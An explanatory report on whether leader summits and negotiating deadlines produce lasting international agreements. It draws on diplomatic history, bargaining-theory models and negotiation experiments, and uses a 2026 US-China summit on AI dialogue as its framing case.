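# Do leader summits and deadlines produce lasting agreements on emerging technology?

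## Summits, deadlines and what counts as a lasting agreement

When diplomats cannot settle a hard question, governments often bring their leaders together or set a deadline for a deal. Both methods reliably produce documents, but many of these have little visible effect a few years later. Scholars of diplomacy have long asked whether leader summits and deadlines also produce lasting commitments, and the question has become pressing for technologies that are still developing.

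In a recent case, China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026. At the end of the three-day visit, he and President Donald Trump announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives* (Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom, 2026) described the visit as more a display of personal diplomacy than a breakthrough in economic relations. It is unclear how much the meeting itself did to bring about the dialogue and the channel, or what would have to be true in 2030 for them to count as lasting.

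### Leader summits

Scholars have never agreed on what a summit is. The reference work American Foreign Relations quotes one definition that requires a fixed agenda prepared by lower-level conferences, and rejects it as too narrow. Elmer Plischke, who wrote the first comprehensive study of the subject in 1958, used the term for meetings of two or more heads of state or government. The leaders' personal involvement is what matters, so this report counts any meeting of heads of state or government as a leader summit, whether held alone or on the margins of a larger conference.

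The category of "summit" is very broad. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, listed the encounters between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, and counted every face-to-face meeting that included a handshake. The three-day Tehran conference of 1943 and a conversation of about ten minutes between Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin in 2014 each count as one summit.

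Writers on diplomacy usually sort summits by how they come about. *Diplomacy at the Highest Level* (Dunn, 1996) separates institutionalized summits from one-off ones, and most later accounts keep some version of that distinction. Leaders call a one-off summit for a particular purpose, often a crisis or a signing. Serial summits take place at regular or pre-announced intervals, whatever the state of the talks. A meeting on the margins happens because both leaders are attending another event, such as the UN General Assembly or a summit of the G20, the group of major economies. These meetings can also be serial, since the host conference has its own timetable.

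Summits have become more frequent and less often bilateral. By Druckman and Wallensteen's count, thirty of the forty-seven Cold War years passed without an American-Soviet summit, and three-quarters of the meetings that took place were between the two leaders alone. From 1990 the leaders met about every four months, but only roughly a quarter of those meetings were bilateral. Trump and Xi also moved toward more frequent meetings in 2026. After their May meeting, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, expected four meetings within the year (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026). Trump had already named the date of the September meeting at a state dinner on 14 May.

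Druckman and Wallensteen point out that when summits are rare, expectations rise, and so does sensitivity about who invites whom and where. When summits are routine, each one has lower stakes. Leaders can then leave a question open without anyone declaring a failure, but they also have less reason to settle it that day.

Officials, whom diplomats call sherpas, do most of the work out of the leaders' sight. They agree the agenda, draft the text and narrow the list of open points. The leaders then approve what the officials have negotiated, decide what the officials could not, or order new talks, and they may do more than one of these. Ordering new talks can be the most useful part of an otherwise ceremonial meeting, because both bureaucracies then know that their superiors want a result. Leaders sometimes bargain in person, with mixed results. At Camp David in 1978, direct meetings deepened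 the dislike between Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, and President Jimmy Carter ended up dealing with each man separately.

### Deadlines

Summits and deadlines are closely related tools. Berridge (2015), in the negotiation textbook *Diplomacy*, discusses both in a chapter on diplomatic momentum, which is about keeping talks moving once they have started. The chapter covers deadlines, publicity, "metaphors of movement" (a negotiator calls the talks a train that nobody can now leave), and raising the level of the talks, of which a leader summit is the extreme case. The underlying worry is that other business will distract senior people, and a deadline helps keep their attention on the talks. Pinfari (2010), in *Time to Agree*, a doctoral thesis on peace negotiations, quotes an earlier article in which Berridge argued that settlements need a favourable combination of circumstances,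 that such combinations are easily upset, and that a lost moment may not come back for a long time.

Some deadlines work better than others. An artificial deadline is one that the negotiators or their leaders chose, while a practical deadline comes from an outside event. Berridge's examples of practical deadlines include a scheduled election, the opening of another conference, the expiry of a ceasefire and the end of a key party's authority to negotiate. The people who set an artificial deadline can move it without changing anything outside the talks, and all the negotiators know this. The tariff truce between the United States and China, for example, ran to a date that the two governments had picked, and in September 2026 they extended it, as The News International reported in *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). An election, by contrast, takes place whether or not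 the negotiators have finished, and they may then have to deal with a different government. Berridge says that artificial deadlines are not deadlines at all unless the parties tie them to a date that already has some meaning, such as the anniversary of a treaty or a religious festival.

The 2015 nuclear talks with Iran had both kinds of deadline, nine days apart. The negotiators chose the first, 30 June. An article in HuffPost UK criticised the many false deadlines before it, but called this one pivotal because extra provisions for review by the US Congress would apply from 9 July. Ross (2015), in *Don't Let the Deadline Drive the Deal*, drew on his years as an American negotiator and saw merit both in holding to the June date and in the fear that Iran would use it to extract concessions. The talks ran past both dates, and the parties announced their agreement on 14 July. Missing 30 June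 had no formal consequence, but missing 9 July doubled the time Congress had to examine the deal, from thirty days to sixty. A practical deadline therefore does not guarantee punctuality, but missing it has a consequence that the negotiators cannot waive.

Pinfari thinks writers make too much of the distinction between the two kinds of date. In his view, a date creates pressure only if the other side believes in it, and that depends on how credibly someone has committed to it. Many anniversaries would suit a signing, and a delegate who announces a flight home can book a later one. The objection is sound as far as perception goes, and the deadline effect, in which deals bunch up just before a date, presumably depends on perception too. But what happens after one kind of date has moved still differs from what happens after the other has passed.

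Galbraith (2015), in *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law*, traces a further complication, the legal status of deadlines, through the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy their stocks. Talks began in the late 1960s and had no end date for most of two decades. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush called for a target date. The negotiators gave themselves one more year, a target with no legal force, and a final text went to the UN General Assembly in September 1992.

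The treaty's own start date did put pressure on governments to ratify. The convention would take effect 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, and once that ratification arrived, nobody could change the date, which was 29 April 1997. The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 five days beforehand, and fourteen countries ratified in the final week. Yet Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had exaggerated what the Senate would lose by waiting. Some of the losses she listed came from staying outside the treaty altogether, and the real cut-off for a seat on its executive council probably fell about a week after the start date. Even a fixed date worked partly through what people believed about it, which is Pinfari's point.

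### The forms an agreement can take

Agreements also differ in how firmly they tie a government's hands. The table runs from the loosest form to the tightest.

| Form | What the governments do | What it takes to walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Separate statements | Each publishes its own account of what the leaders agreed | Nothing formal; the accounts may differ from the start |
| Joint statement | They agree on one text, which creates no legal duty | Some embarrassment |
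| Detailed non-binding arrangement, such as a memorandum of understanding | Officials write down who will do what, and often by when | Embarrassment, plus a failure that others can point to |
| Signed but unratified treaty | They sign, and accept a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime | An announcement that the state will not ratify |
| Binding executive agreement | They accept a legal duty without a special vote in the legislature | Notice or breach; a new leader can often withdraw alone |
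| Ratified treaty in force | They complete their domestic approval procedures and accept full legal duties | Formal withdrawal, usually after a notice period, or a breach of international law |

The September 2026 summit produced the loosest kind of text. The White House issued *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs separately issued *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews.com, compares the American wording on the AI dialogue with that of China's State Council. The United States promised the next exchange "by" November and China promised it "in" November, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text.

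An agreement is binding if its text creates duties under international law, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although one of the ministers denied having intended to make one. Governments do not always want the most binding form available. Berridge's chapter on packaging agreements covers signalling importance, convenience and saving face as well as legal obligation. Ratifying a treaty is also slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect more than four years later, and in the United States a treaty of that kind needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

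The ranking therefore measures how hard it is to leave an agreement, not how long agreements last, which has to be established from the record.

### Three tests of durability

A "lasting" agreement can mean at least three things: one that is still in force, or still observed, after a given time (survival); one whose parties do what the text says (compliance); or one that makes the parties behave differently from how they would have without it (effect).

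Survival, compliance and effect are different things, as an invented example shows. Two countries each promise to fly no more than ten military drones a year over a disputed sea for five years. The northern country used to fly forty a year and cuts the number to fourteen. The southern country flies none, because it owns no drone that can reach the sea. Neither renounces the promise during the five years, so it survives. The northern country breaks it every year but makes twenty-six fewer flights annually, so the promise has a large effect if nothing else explains the drop. The southern country always complies, but the promise doesn't change its behaviour.

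Real treaties show the same pattern. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is still in force, gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension of five. American officials had supported these dates because they believed these would leave a very safe margin. The United States and Russia both missed the final limit of April 2012. The United States did so knowingly, neither speeding up enough to finish in time nor asking for an amendment. One official told a Senate subcommittee in 2005 that lateness would not fatally damage American influence as long as the work visibly continued. According to Galbraith, in 2015 the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its declared stock and Russia about 60 per cent. Russia reported finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023. On a strict reading of the text, the two largest holders failed to comply, but it would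 be perverse to judge the treaty on that alone.

Syria is a harder case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under a set of short deadlines and missed several of them, but 94 per cent of its declared stockpile was gone by August 2014. The deadlines gave outsiders a way to measure its progress. But the government appears to have kept using chlorine as a weapon, which the declared stockpile figures do not capture.

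Effect is the test that matters most and the hardest to apply. In 1985, well before the treaty existed, Congress ordered the American army to destroy most of its stockpile. Some of those weapons would therefore have been destroyed without the treaty, but we can only guess how many and how soon.

### The selection problem

The same selection problem affects nearly all the evidence on summits. Leaders dislike going home without an agreement, so their staffs prefer to schedule a meeting when a text is almost ready. The number of agreements signed at summits will therefore be high even if the meetings contributed nothing. Druckman and Wallensteen have a separate category, "symbolic" summits, for meetings whose main purpose was to sign something already negotiated or to reaffirm the relationship. They include the 1987 Washington summit, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed their missile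 treaty.

The bias can also run the other way. Leaders sometimes meet because relations are bad, and if summits attract the hardest disputes, a poor record is weak evidence against them. Researchers have not settled which tendency is stronger. Johan Galtung argued in 1964 that great-power rivals meet less when the world is sharply divided. His data fitted, but he had ended his period of division in May 1955, two months before the first big East-West summit, and that choice of date nearly guaranteed the result. William Thompson and George Modelski examined 124 summits between 1948 and 1971 and could not link the number of meetings to military spending or to the intensity of conflict. They concluded that summits at least partly reflect strains among the great powers. On that reading, the number of summits is an indicator of relations but is little help in explaining what changes them.

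Deadlines raise the same doubt. Galbraith credits the 1991 target date with speeding up the chemical weapons talks, and the sequence of events is consistent with that. But the Cold War was ending at the same time, and a president may well call for a target date because an agreement already looks close. No one can observe how the same talks would have gone that year without the date.

Researchers can partly get around this problem in three ways. They can study serial summits whose dates were fixed a year ahead, which are better evidence than one-off summits because the date was set before anyone knew whether a text would be ready. Experimenters can assign deadlines at random, though only to people bargaining over small stakes. Historians can search the documents for points that leaders settled after officials had failed to. None of these methods is conclusive for a single summit, and claims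 that a particular meeting "produced" an agreement deserve suspicion unless someone can say on which disputed point the parties changed position there.

### What is different about emerging technology

Most of the agreements with a long record concern things that change little. Mustard gas in 2012 was the same substance as in 1993, and inspectors could check a declared number of tonnes. The capabilities of an AI system, or the methods of an attack on a computer network, can change substantially between a summit and the first review of what the leaders promised there. The chemical weapons treaty took two decades to negotiate, and these technologies would go through many generations in that time. Survival therefore means something different for agreements about them, because a promise about a particular kind of system can remain in force, with everyone complying, after the parties have stopped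 using that kind of system.

The other difference is that private firms, which do not sign agreements between states, hold much of the knowledge about what the newest AI systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. The chemical weapons that the superpowers agreed to destroy were in their own arsenals. A government that promises to warn another of an AI incident may first have to learn of it from a company. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping its promise, therefore depends on access that leaders may not be able to grant without new domestic rules.

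Drafters can write an agreement in general terms, which stay current longer but are so loose that almost nothing would violate them. They can also use precise terms, which let others check compliance but may be out of date within a year or two.

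## What bargaining theory predicts about deadlines and leaders' meetings

Game theorists treat a negotiation as a series of offers between parties who each know something the other does not, usually the worst terms they would accept. They ask what a rational negotiator would do if the other side were rational too. This approach leaves out a great deal, such as tiredness and vanity, but it separates the reasons governments sign an agreement from the reasons they keep it, which are often confused after a successful summit.

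### Why deals wait for the deadline

Suppose a deal is worth 10 in total, and A makes a final offer, which B can only accept or reject. B will reject anything below what it can get by walking away, which is either 2 or 6. B knows which, but A knows only that there is a 60 per cent chance it is 2 and a 40 per cent chance it is 6.

If A loses nothing when talks fail, an offer of 2 leaves A with 8 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, for an average of 4.8. An offer of 6 always succeeds but leaves A with 4. A therefore offers 2, and the talks fail 40 per cent of the time, even though some deal would always have left both sides better off than no deal.

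Now suppose that A's leader makes the offer at a summit and would suffer a political loss of 3 by going home without a deal. An offer of 2 now yields A 3.6 on average (4.8 minus 40 per cent of 3), while an offer of 6 still yields 4. A therefore offers 6, and a deal is certain. A switches to the higher offer once its loss from failure exceeds 2.

This pressure on A benefits B. If B instead loses 3 from failure and A loses nothing, B will settle for 3 less than before, so A offers 3, keeps 7, and a deal is again certain. In this example, a deal is certain whenever the two sides' losses from failure add up to more than 2, and how those losses are divided affects only the terms. Both governments therefore want the meeting to matter, and each wants to look as if it could leave without losing much.

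The parties wait because nobody believes an early "final offer." B knows that while time remains, A can improve the offer after a refusal, so B will settle early only if it has a great deal to gain. At the deadline, A can no longer make a better offer, and many of those who were waiting accept.

A second example shows the effect. B's gain from a deal is now equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, and A demands a payment out of it. There are two rounds, and waiting for the second reduces the value of everything by a tenth. A cannot promise in the first round what it will demand in the second. Working backwards from the second round gives these results, rounded:

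| | Failure costs A nothing | Failure costs A 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's demand in the first round | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| A's demand at the deadline | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Chance of a deal in the first round | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of a deal at the deadline | 42% | 52% |
| Chance of no deal | 42% | 32% |
| Share of all deals that come at the deadline | 73% | 77% |

When the consequences of failure get worse, A lowers both demands, so waiting is as attractive to B as before. All the extra agreement comes at the deadline. Economists find the same pattern in more general models, where the parties can make offers as often as they like. Some deals close gradually before the deadline, and a block of them closes at the deadline. Worse consequences of failure lead to more agreement and push a larger share of it to the last moment. The theory therefore predicts a frantic final night even when the negotiators are competent,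 so such a night is poor evidence that they were careless.

Some delay is also useful. If two governments disagree partly because each knows things the other doesn't, talking gives them a chance to share this information, and a very early deadline leaves them less time to do so.

The result changes when deadlines are secret. *Bargaining with Deadlines*, a theoretical analysis of automated negotiation, covers the case where each side has its own firm deadline and hides it. Both sides then wait until the earlier deadline, when the side facing it concedes everything. Neither can propose a compromise sooner without suggesting that its own time is short. This result is too extreme for diplomacy, where waiting hurts both sides and dates leak. But it helps explain why a negotiator might prefer a deadline that binds both governments over a private one, such as a leader's need for good news before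 an election.

### Why a signed deal may not last

Suppose the two sides have signed a deal. Each gains 1 per period while both keep it. A side that breaks it gains 3 at once and nothing afterwards, because the other side stops cooperating. Let δ, the discount factor, be today's value of a gain of 1 in the next period. Keeping the deal forever is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + ... = 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 only if δ is at least 2/3.

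This condition does not include the harm leaders suffer if a summit fails. Once they have signed, they have avoided that harm, so it cannot deter them from cheating later. A summit can raise the chance of a signature from 60 per cent to certainty without changing the chance that the leaders keep their promise.

The condition does depend on other factors. The discount factor reflects both the parties' patience and the chance that the deal will still matter. If a government values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's and sees a 70 per cent chance that the promise will still be relevant by then, its discount factor is 0.63, just too low. Slow detection raises the required discount factor, to about 0.82 if a cheat can collect 3 in each of two periods before the other side notices. A public penalty of 1 for breaking the promise lowers it to 1/2. A leader's reputation can therefore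 make a deal last, but only if people will still be paying attention when the leader breaks it.

Scholars had long held that a long "shadow of the future" helps states cooperate, because when the parties give enough weight to later gains and losses, the threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that the same concern for the future also makes agreement harder to reach.

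In Fearon's model, two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers a different one. They then carry out the chosen deal as a repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side gains for a while by cheating although both do better if neither cheats. Discovery ends cooperation for good. The first state will keep a deal if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, and Δ is the time the other side takes to detect cheating and respond. The term a is the gain from cheating, c₁ is the first state's loss if there is no cooperation, and z is its share of the benefits. The same condition applies to the second state, with its own loss and its share, 1 − z. As in the simpler example, a deal is easier to keep when states are patient and detect cheating quickly.

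How an agreement divides the gains also affects how long it lasts. Between equally powerful states, an even split is the easiest to keep, because under an uneven one the side with the worse terms has more to gain by reneging. Summit pressure may therefore affect durability indirectly, through the split. If A offers 6 to avoid a failure, it accepts the smaller share and will be the first to consider leaving.

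Patience has the opposite effect on the earlier contest over terms. If the better deal gives the first state x and the worse one y, winning is worth (x − y)/r, which grows as r falls. Waiting another month also costs a patient state less. When the states do not settle at once, their average wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In one of Fearon's illustrations, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the least efficient equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discount the future by only 5 per cent a year, the average wait under the same formula doubles from one year to two, and the chance of agreement within the first year falls to 39 per cent.

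The model also predicts that states settle sooner when the gains will disappear after a certain time. This is relevant to technology that becomes outdated quickly, because governments have little reason to spend two years fighting over terms that will matter for three years. They also have less reason to comply with those terms after agreeing to them.

Trade talks offer some support. Fearon found that deadlines the negotiators set themselves had largely failed to draw out their real minimum terms. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's negotiating authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the Europeans let even that kind of deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. This time the law allowed an extension, which may have made the first of these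 deadlines less believable.

The theory is weaker when governments can compromise. Fearon assumed that only two deals were feasible. If the parties can propose any compromise, some models predict immediate agreement and others a long standoff. Fearon also lacked a good measure of how patient leaders are. He compared border disputes, which drag on, with joint interventions in currency markets, which governments arrange quickly. The contrast fits his argument, but border disputes and currency interventions differ in many other ways.

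### Why good compliance can mislead

States keep most of their agreements with little enforcement, which is odd if so much depends on it. A group of lawyers and political scientists, often called the managerial school, took this record as evidence that agreements usually need little enforcement. They thought most breaches come from ambiguous texts, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and that help and discussion resolve them better than punishment.

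Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which promises to make. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

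The depth of an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, whether or not they actually do so. Downs and colleagues considered a case in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States that can threaten only mild punishment will therefore make shallow agreements and comply with them.

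Several historical cases fit this. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before states had ratified it. When governments made deeper trade commitments in the Uruguay Round, they also strengthened enforcement. A government that lost a dispute could previously block the ruling, but now a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious but had little enforcement. It let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, and both ended up closer to 36,000. Japan broke the limits systematically and often in secret.

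The missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War seem to contradict the claim that deep agreements need strong enforcement, because they were deep and made little provision for it. Downs and colleagues doubted that the reductions were as deep as they looked, since the Soviet system was collapsing and might not have built the weapons anyway. That may be right, but it also rules out the best counterexamples to the claim.

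Summits make shallow promises more tempting. Leaders who need a text by the end of the meeting, and who know that nobody will enforce it, can promise what both governments already planned to do.

### What leaders can add

So far, A and B could be anyone with authority to negotiate. The case for sending heads of government is that they can do three things officials usually cannot.

One thing leaders can do is overrule their own ministries. In Fearon's model, states are stuck with two possible deals because a third is hard to produce. Each new offer needs the consent of departments and interest groups at home, so delegations repeat the old one and wait. A president can end the wait by ordering the departments to accept a compromise. If the new deal lies between the two old ones, it also gives both sides a tolerable share, which makes it easier to keep. The argument is limited because a leader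 cannot give orders to the legislature or to a foreign company.

Failure is also more damaging when leaders attend, because their public reputations are at stake. John Evans, a historian of the Kennedy Round whom Fearon quotes, thought delay in trade talks was necessary because it increased the political damage to any government that appeared to have wrecked them. That pressure took years to build in Geneva. A summit with a televised ending may create it in two days, but as the discount-factor example showed, it is pressure to sign.

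Finally, leaders who meet can form a personal view of each other. Theorists usually expect governments to believe only costly signals, which are actions that an insincere government would be unwilling to take. *The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo, 2012) argues that leaders also treat their own impressions of a counterpart as credible evidence of sincerity. It examines how Neville Chamberlain judged Germany in the late 1930s and Ronald Reagan judged the Soviet Union in the late 1980s.

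The first bargaining example shows roughly how much A gains by judging B accurately. If A could tell which kind of B it faced, it would offer 2 or 6 accordingly, every negotiation would succeed, and A would average 6.4 instead of 4.8. If A's judgement is right three times in four, A averages 5.4 and the talks fail only 10 per cent of the time. The judgement helps only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time, because A would be right 60 per cent of the time by always assuming that B will accept 2. B also has good reason to act as if it won't accept 2, which makes it harder for A to judge correctly.

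Chamberlain's case shows the danger, since Germany broke the Munich agreement within six months of his last meeting with Hitler. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* (2016) with Keren Yarhi-Milo reports that leaders more generally rely on vivid information, such as one-to-one meetings, and often ignore their own experts, who look at evidence such as military capability. Both supporters and critics of summits can use this finding, because a leader who trusts a personal impression may see a change that analysts have missed, as Reagan arguably did, or may reject good advice.

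Whether two leaders get on may depend less on their characters than on how their meeting goes. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) takes four conditions for bonding from the sociologist Randall Collins: the two people meet in person, outsiders are kept out, both focus on the same thing, and they share a mood. If any condition is missing, Holmes and Wheeler expect no bond or a hostile one. Repeated meetings help, and Holmes and Wheeler stress that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at four summits between 1985 and 1988, each time picking up where they had left off.

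A short visit full of ceremonies and large delegations meets few of these conditions. But Holmes and Wheeler offer a theory to test, and part of their evidence comes from research on 1,100 four-minute speed dates. They admit that earlier work on personal diplomacy, including their own, focused on meetings that went well. At the 1961 Vienna summit, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev learned a lot about each other's intentions, but Kennedy left feeling beaten. Holmes and Wheeler think the meeting encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba.

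### What leaders' meetings can spoil

The most familiar complaint about deadlines is that they lead to hasty drafting. A leader at the table on the last evening cannot easily check whether a ministry has the staff to carry out a promise, or whether two translations of a sentence mean the same thing. The managerial school, which takes a hopeful view of compliance, attributes most breaches to ambiguity and lack of capacity, and hurried drafting makes both more likely. Haste causes these problems when the text itself is drafted on the last night. The bunching of deals at a deadline does not prove that this happened, because officials may have finished every clause weeks earlier and left only one number for the leaders to settle.

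Vagueness may be more serious, because it can cancel the benefit of the deadline. In the summit where A loses 3 if the talks fail, A makes the generous offer. A would lose less if the leaders could sign a general statement of friendship after a refusal, because the failure would be less embarrassing. If the statement reduced A's loss to below 2, A would go back to offering 2. The talks on substance would again fail 40 per cent of the time, but the public would see a signing ceremony. Pressure to produce "something" is therefore much weaker than pressure to produce a particular result, and a deadline works better if the leaders have said beforehand what would count as failure.

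Fearon expected that governments that cannot monitor a deal will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. A vague framework can still be a genuine first step if it organises later talks, but on the day of signing it may look exactly like an agreement that nobody intends to follow up.

A deal that rests on two leaders' personal relationship is also at risk if either leaves office. Suppose each has an 85 per cent chance of still being in office next year. The chance that both will be is about 72 per cent. If they also value next year at 90 per cent of this year, the discount factor is 0.65, slightly below the 2/3 that the deal needs. Holmes and Wheeler credit Reagan and Gorbachev with settling differences between their states, but add that the settlement was temporary. Leaders can reduce this risk by handing the work to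 officials who will outlast them, though these may be the same officials the leaders had to overrule.

### Predictions that evidence can test

These arguments lead to several expectations, some of which would be embarrassing for the theory if they failed.

- Agreements should bunch just before a date that both sides believe in, and more so when failure is expensive. Experimenters can test this directly, and records of real settlements offer a check outside the laboratory. Dates that the parties have already moved should have less effect.
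- Pressure at a summit should produce more signatures without making promises of similar depth last longer. Deals in which one side gave way heavily at the end should do worse. If high-pressure agreements turn out to last longer than others, the theory has missed something, perhaps the cost to leaders of breaking a promise that they made in public.
- Where the parties cannot detect cheating, they should sign shallow or vague promises. Compliance may then be excellent and the effect close to nothing.
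- A leaders' meeting should help most when the obstacle is a divided government or doubt about the other side's intentions. It should help least when the obstacle is verification.
- Serial summits should make promises easier to keep, since the next meeting gives each side something to lose. They should also tempt leaders to postpone hard questions, unless some outside event makes waiting costly.
- If personal trust is what holds an agreement together, it should weaken when one of the leaders leaves office. If the agreement rests on continuing benefits and good monitoring, a change of leader should make much less difference.

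## Experiments on time pressure and face-to-face talks

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by giving similar pairs of people the same dispute and varying only the time allowed or the way they communicate.

### Waiting for the last moment

In 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published one of the first economic experiments on deadlines. Anonymous pairs used computers to bargain over lottery tickets for cash prizes within a fixed time, and many of their deals came just before the end. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, note that this bunching persisted even when changes to the game altered the terms of the deals. They cite a sample of American civil cases in which 70 per cent settled in the thirty days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

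Late deals don't show why people wait, since people may need the time to reach a deal. Gneezy and colleagues therefore designed a game that takes very little time to play. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, each worth five US cents. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. Without a time limit, a purely selfish responder should hold out for 24 tokens, because the proposer would rather finish with one token than with none. With a time limit, the proposer should wait until the last second, when the responder no longer has time to ask for more, and offer a single token.

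Ninety-six people, mostly students in Boston, played 25 games each, with a new partner drawn at random every time.

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted offer, out of 25 tokens | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games that ended in a deal | 262 of 300 | 359 of 450 | 351 of 450 |
| When the deals came | 42% in the first 40 seconds | 76% in the last 20 seconds | 88% in the last 10 seconds |

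The deadline shifted the terms in the proposer's favour, as the theory predicts, but by only two or three tokens. It also made agreement slower. With a three-minute limit, the last offer came about a minute later on average than with no limit, because proposers were holding back rather than running short of time. Failures rose too, from 13 per cent of games to 20 and 22 per cent, although some of these may have been accidents in which the clock ran out while someone was still deciding.

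In another set of games with 63 people, the proposer could drop one responder and turn to another. The average accepted offer was 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a three-minute one. In the deadline games, players waited longer as they gained experience, and by the last five games responders accepted only 7.1 tokens. Experienced negotiators may therefore wait longer than beginners do.

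In these games everyone knew who would make the last offer. At a summit, either delegation might hope to make it, and both then have a reason to hold something back.

The players also all saw the same clock, whereas negotiators often have deadlines that the other side doesn't know about, and they tend to hide them for fear of looking weak. In experiments published in 2004, Don Moore, who studies judgement and negotiation, found that this fear was usually mistaken. Negotiators expected to do worse if they revealed a final deadline, but they did better, because the deadline ended the talks for both sides and opponents who knew about it conceded sooner. Models of secret deadlines in bargaining theory suggest the opposite. Moore's result depends on the deadline being final and on the other side believing it. A government that only wants good news before an election has no such deadline, because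 talks can continue after the vote.

### Ten minutes against ninety seconds

The most detailed test of tight deadlines, *Bargaining under Time Pressure* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2015), compares a short deadline with a long one. Students at Bilkent University in Turkey took a general-knowledge quiz and then bargained in pairs. The better and worse scorers in each pair played the heads of two departments who had to divide a salary budget. Both learned that the company used to pay the better performer twice as much as the other. The budget had since changed, and the two had to agree on a new split by exchanging offers and typed messages. If they failed, neither earned anything from the bargaining.

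Given the history, the better scorer could reasonably appeal to precedent and the worse scorer to equality. Each pair bargained only once, and the students knew before making an offer how much time they had.

| | Ten minutes | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Opening demands, added together | 119% of the budget | 117% of the budget |
| Offers per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Better scorer's average share in deals | 59% | 60% |
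| Average time taken to reach a deal | 395 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Deals in the last tenth of the time | 41% | 73% |
| Deals in the last five seconds | 31% | 50% |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |

The shorter deadline barely changed what people asked for or the average deal, but it made failure to agree about seven times as common. Another 21 pairs had only 45 seconds, and eight of them failed to agree. Equal splits were less likely with 90 seconds than with ten minutes. It is less clear whether the old two-to-one split became more likely, because the result depends on how the regression is set up.

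Players who reached a deal conceded about as much in 90 seconds as in ten minutes. This comparison makes the short deadline look slightly better than it was, because it leaves out the pairs that failed, who had conceded less. Their opening demands were 22 per cent of the budget apart, compared with 15 per cent for the pairs that agreed. After 45 seconds they had closed only 1 per cent of that gap. They made more offers than the successful pairs in the second half, but three-quarters of the original gap remained at the end. They had enough time to make offers, but seem to have misjudged how long a compromise would take.

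The figures for last-moment deals also need some care, because five seconds is a much larger part of 90 seconds than of ten minutes. The difference is small if the failed pairs are included, with 29 per cent of pairs given ten minutes and 34 per cent of those given 90 seconds settling in the last five seconds.

The students' messages to each other may explain some of the failures. Karagözoğlu and Kocher sorted the messages by topic and found a similar mix under both time limits, with fairness the most common topic. But the 178 students with ten minutes sent 808 messages, about 4.5 each, while the 140 with 90 seconds sent 117, fewer than one each. Those in a hurry mostly exchanged numbers without giving reasons. The views of a fair split that students had stated before bargaining also influenced the terms less when time was short.

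For summits, this suggests that a tight deadline is most dangerous when the two sides start far apart and each has a principle to defend. Officials who narrow the gap beforehand remove much of that danger. The experiment included no such preparation, so it more closely resembles a summit held without preparatory talks.

### Why other experiments disagree

Most earlier research found more favorable effects from deadlines. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, pooled the results of many experiments and found that high time pressure made negotiators concede more, cooperate more and reach agreement more often. The effect on their strategy was larger in simple negotiations than in complex ones, and smaller when the opponent was tough and inflexible. Rewards for good performance also reduced the effect on cooperation.

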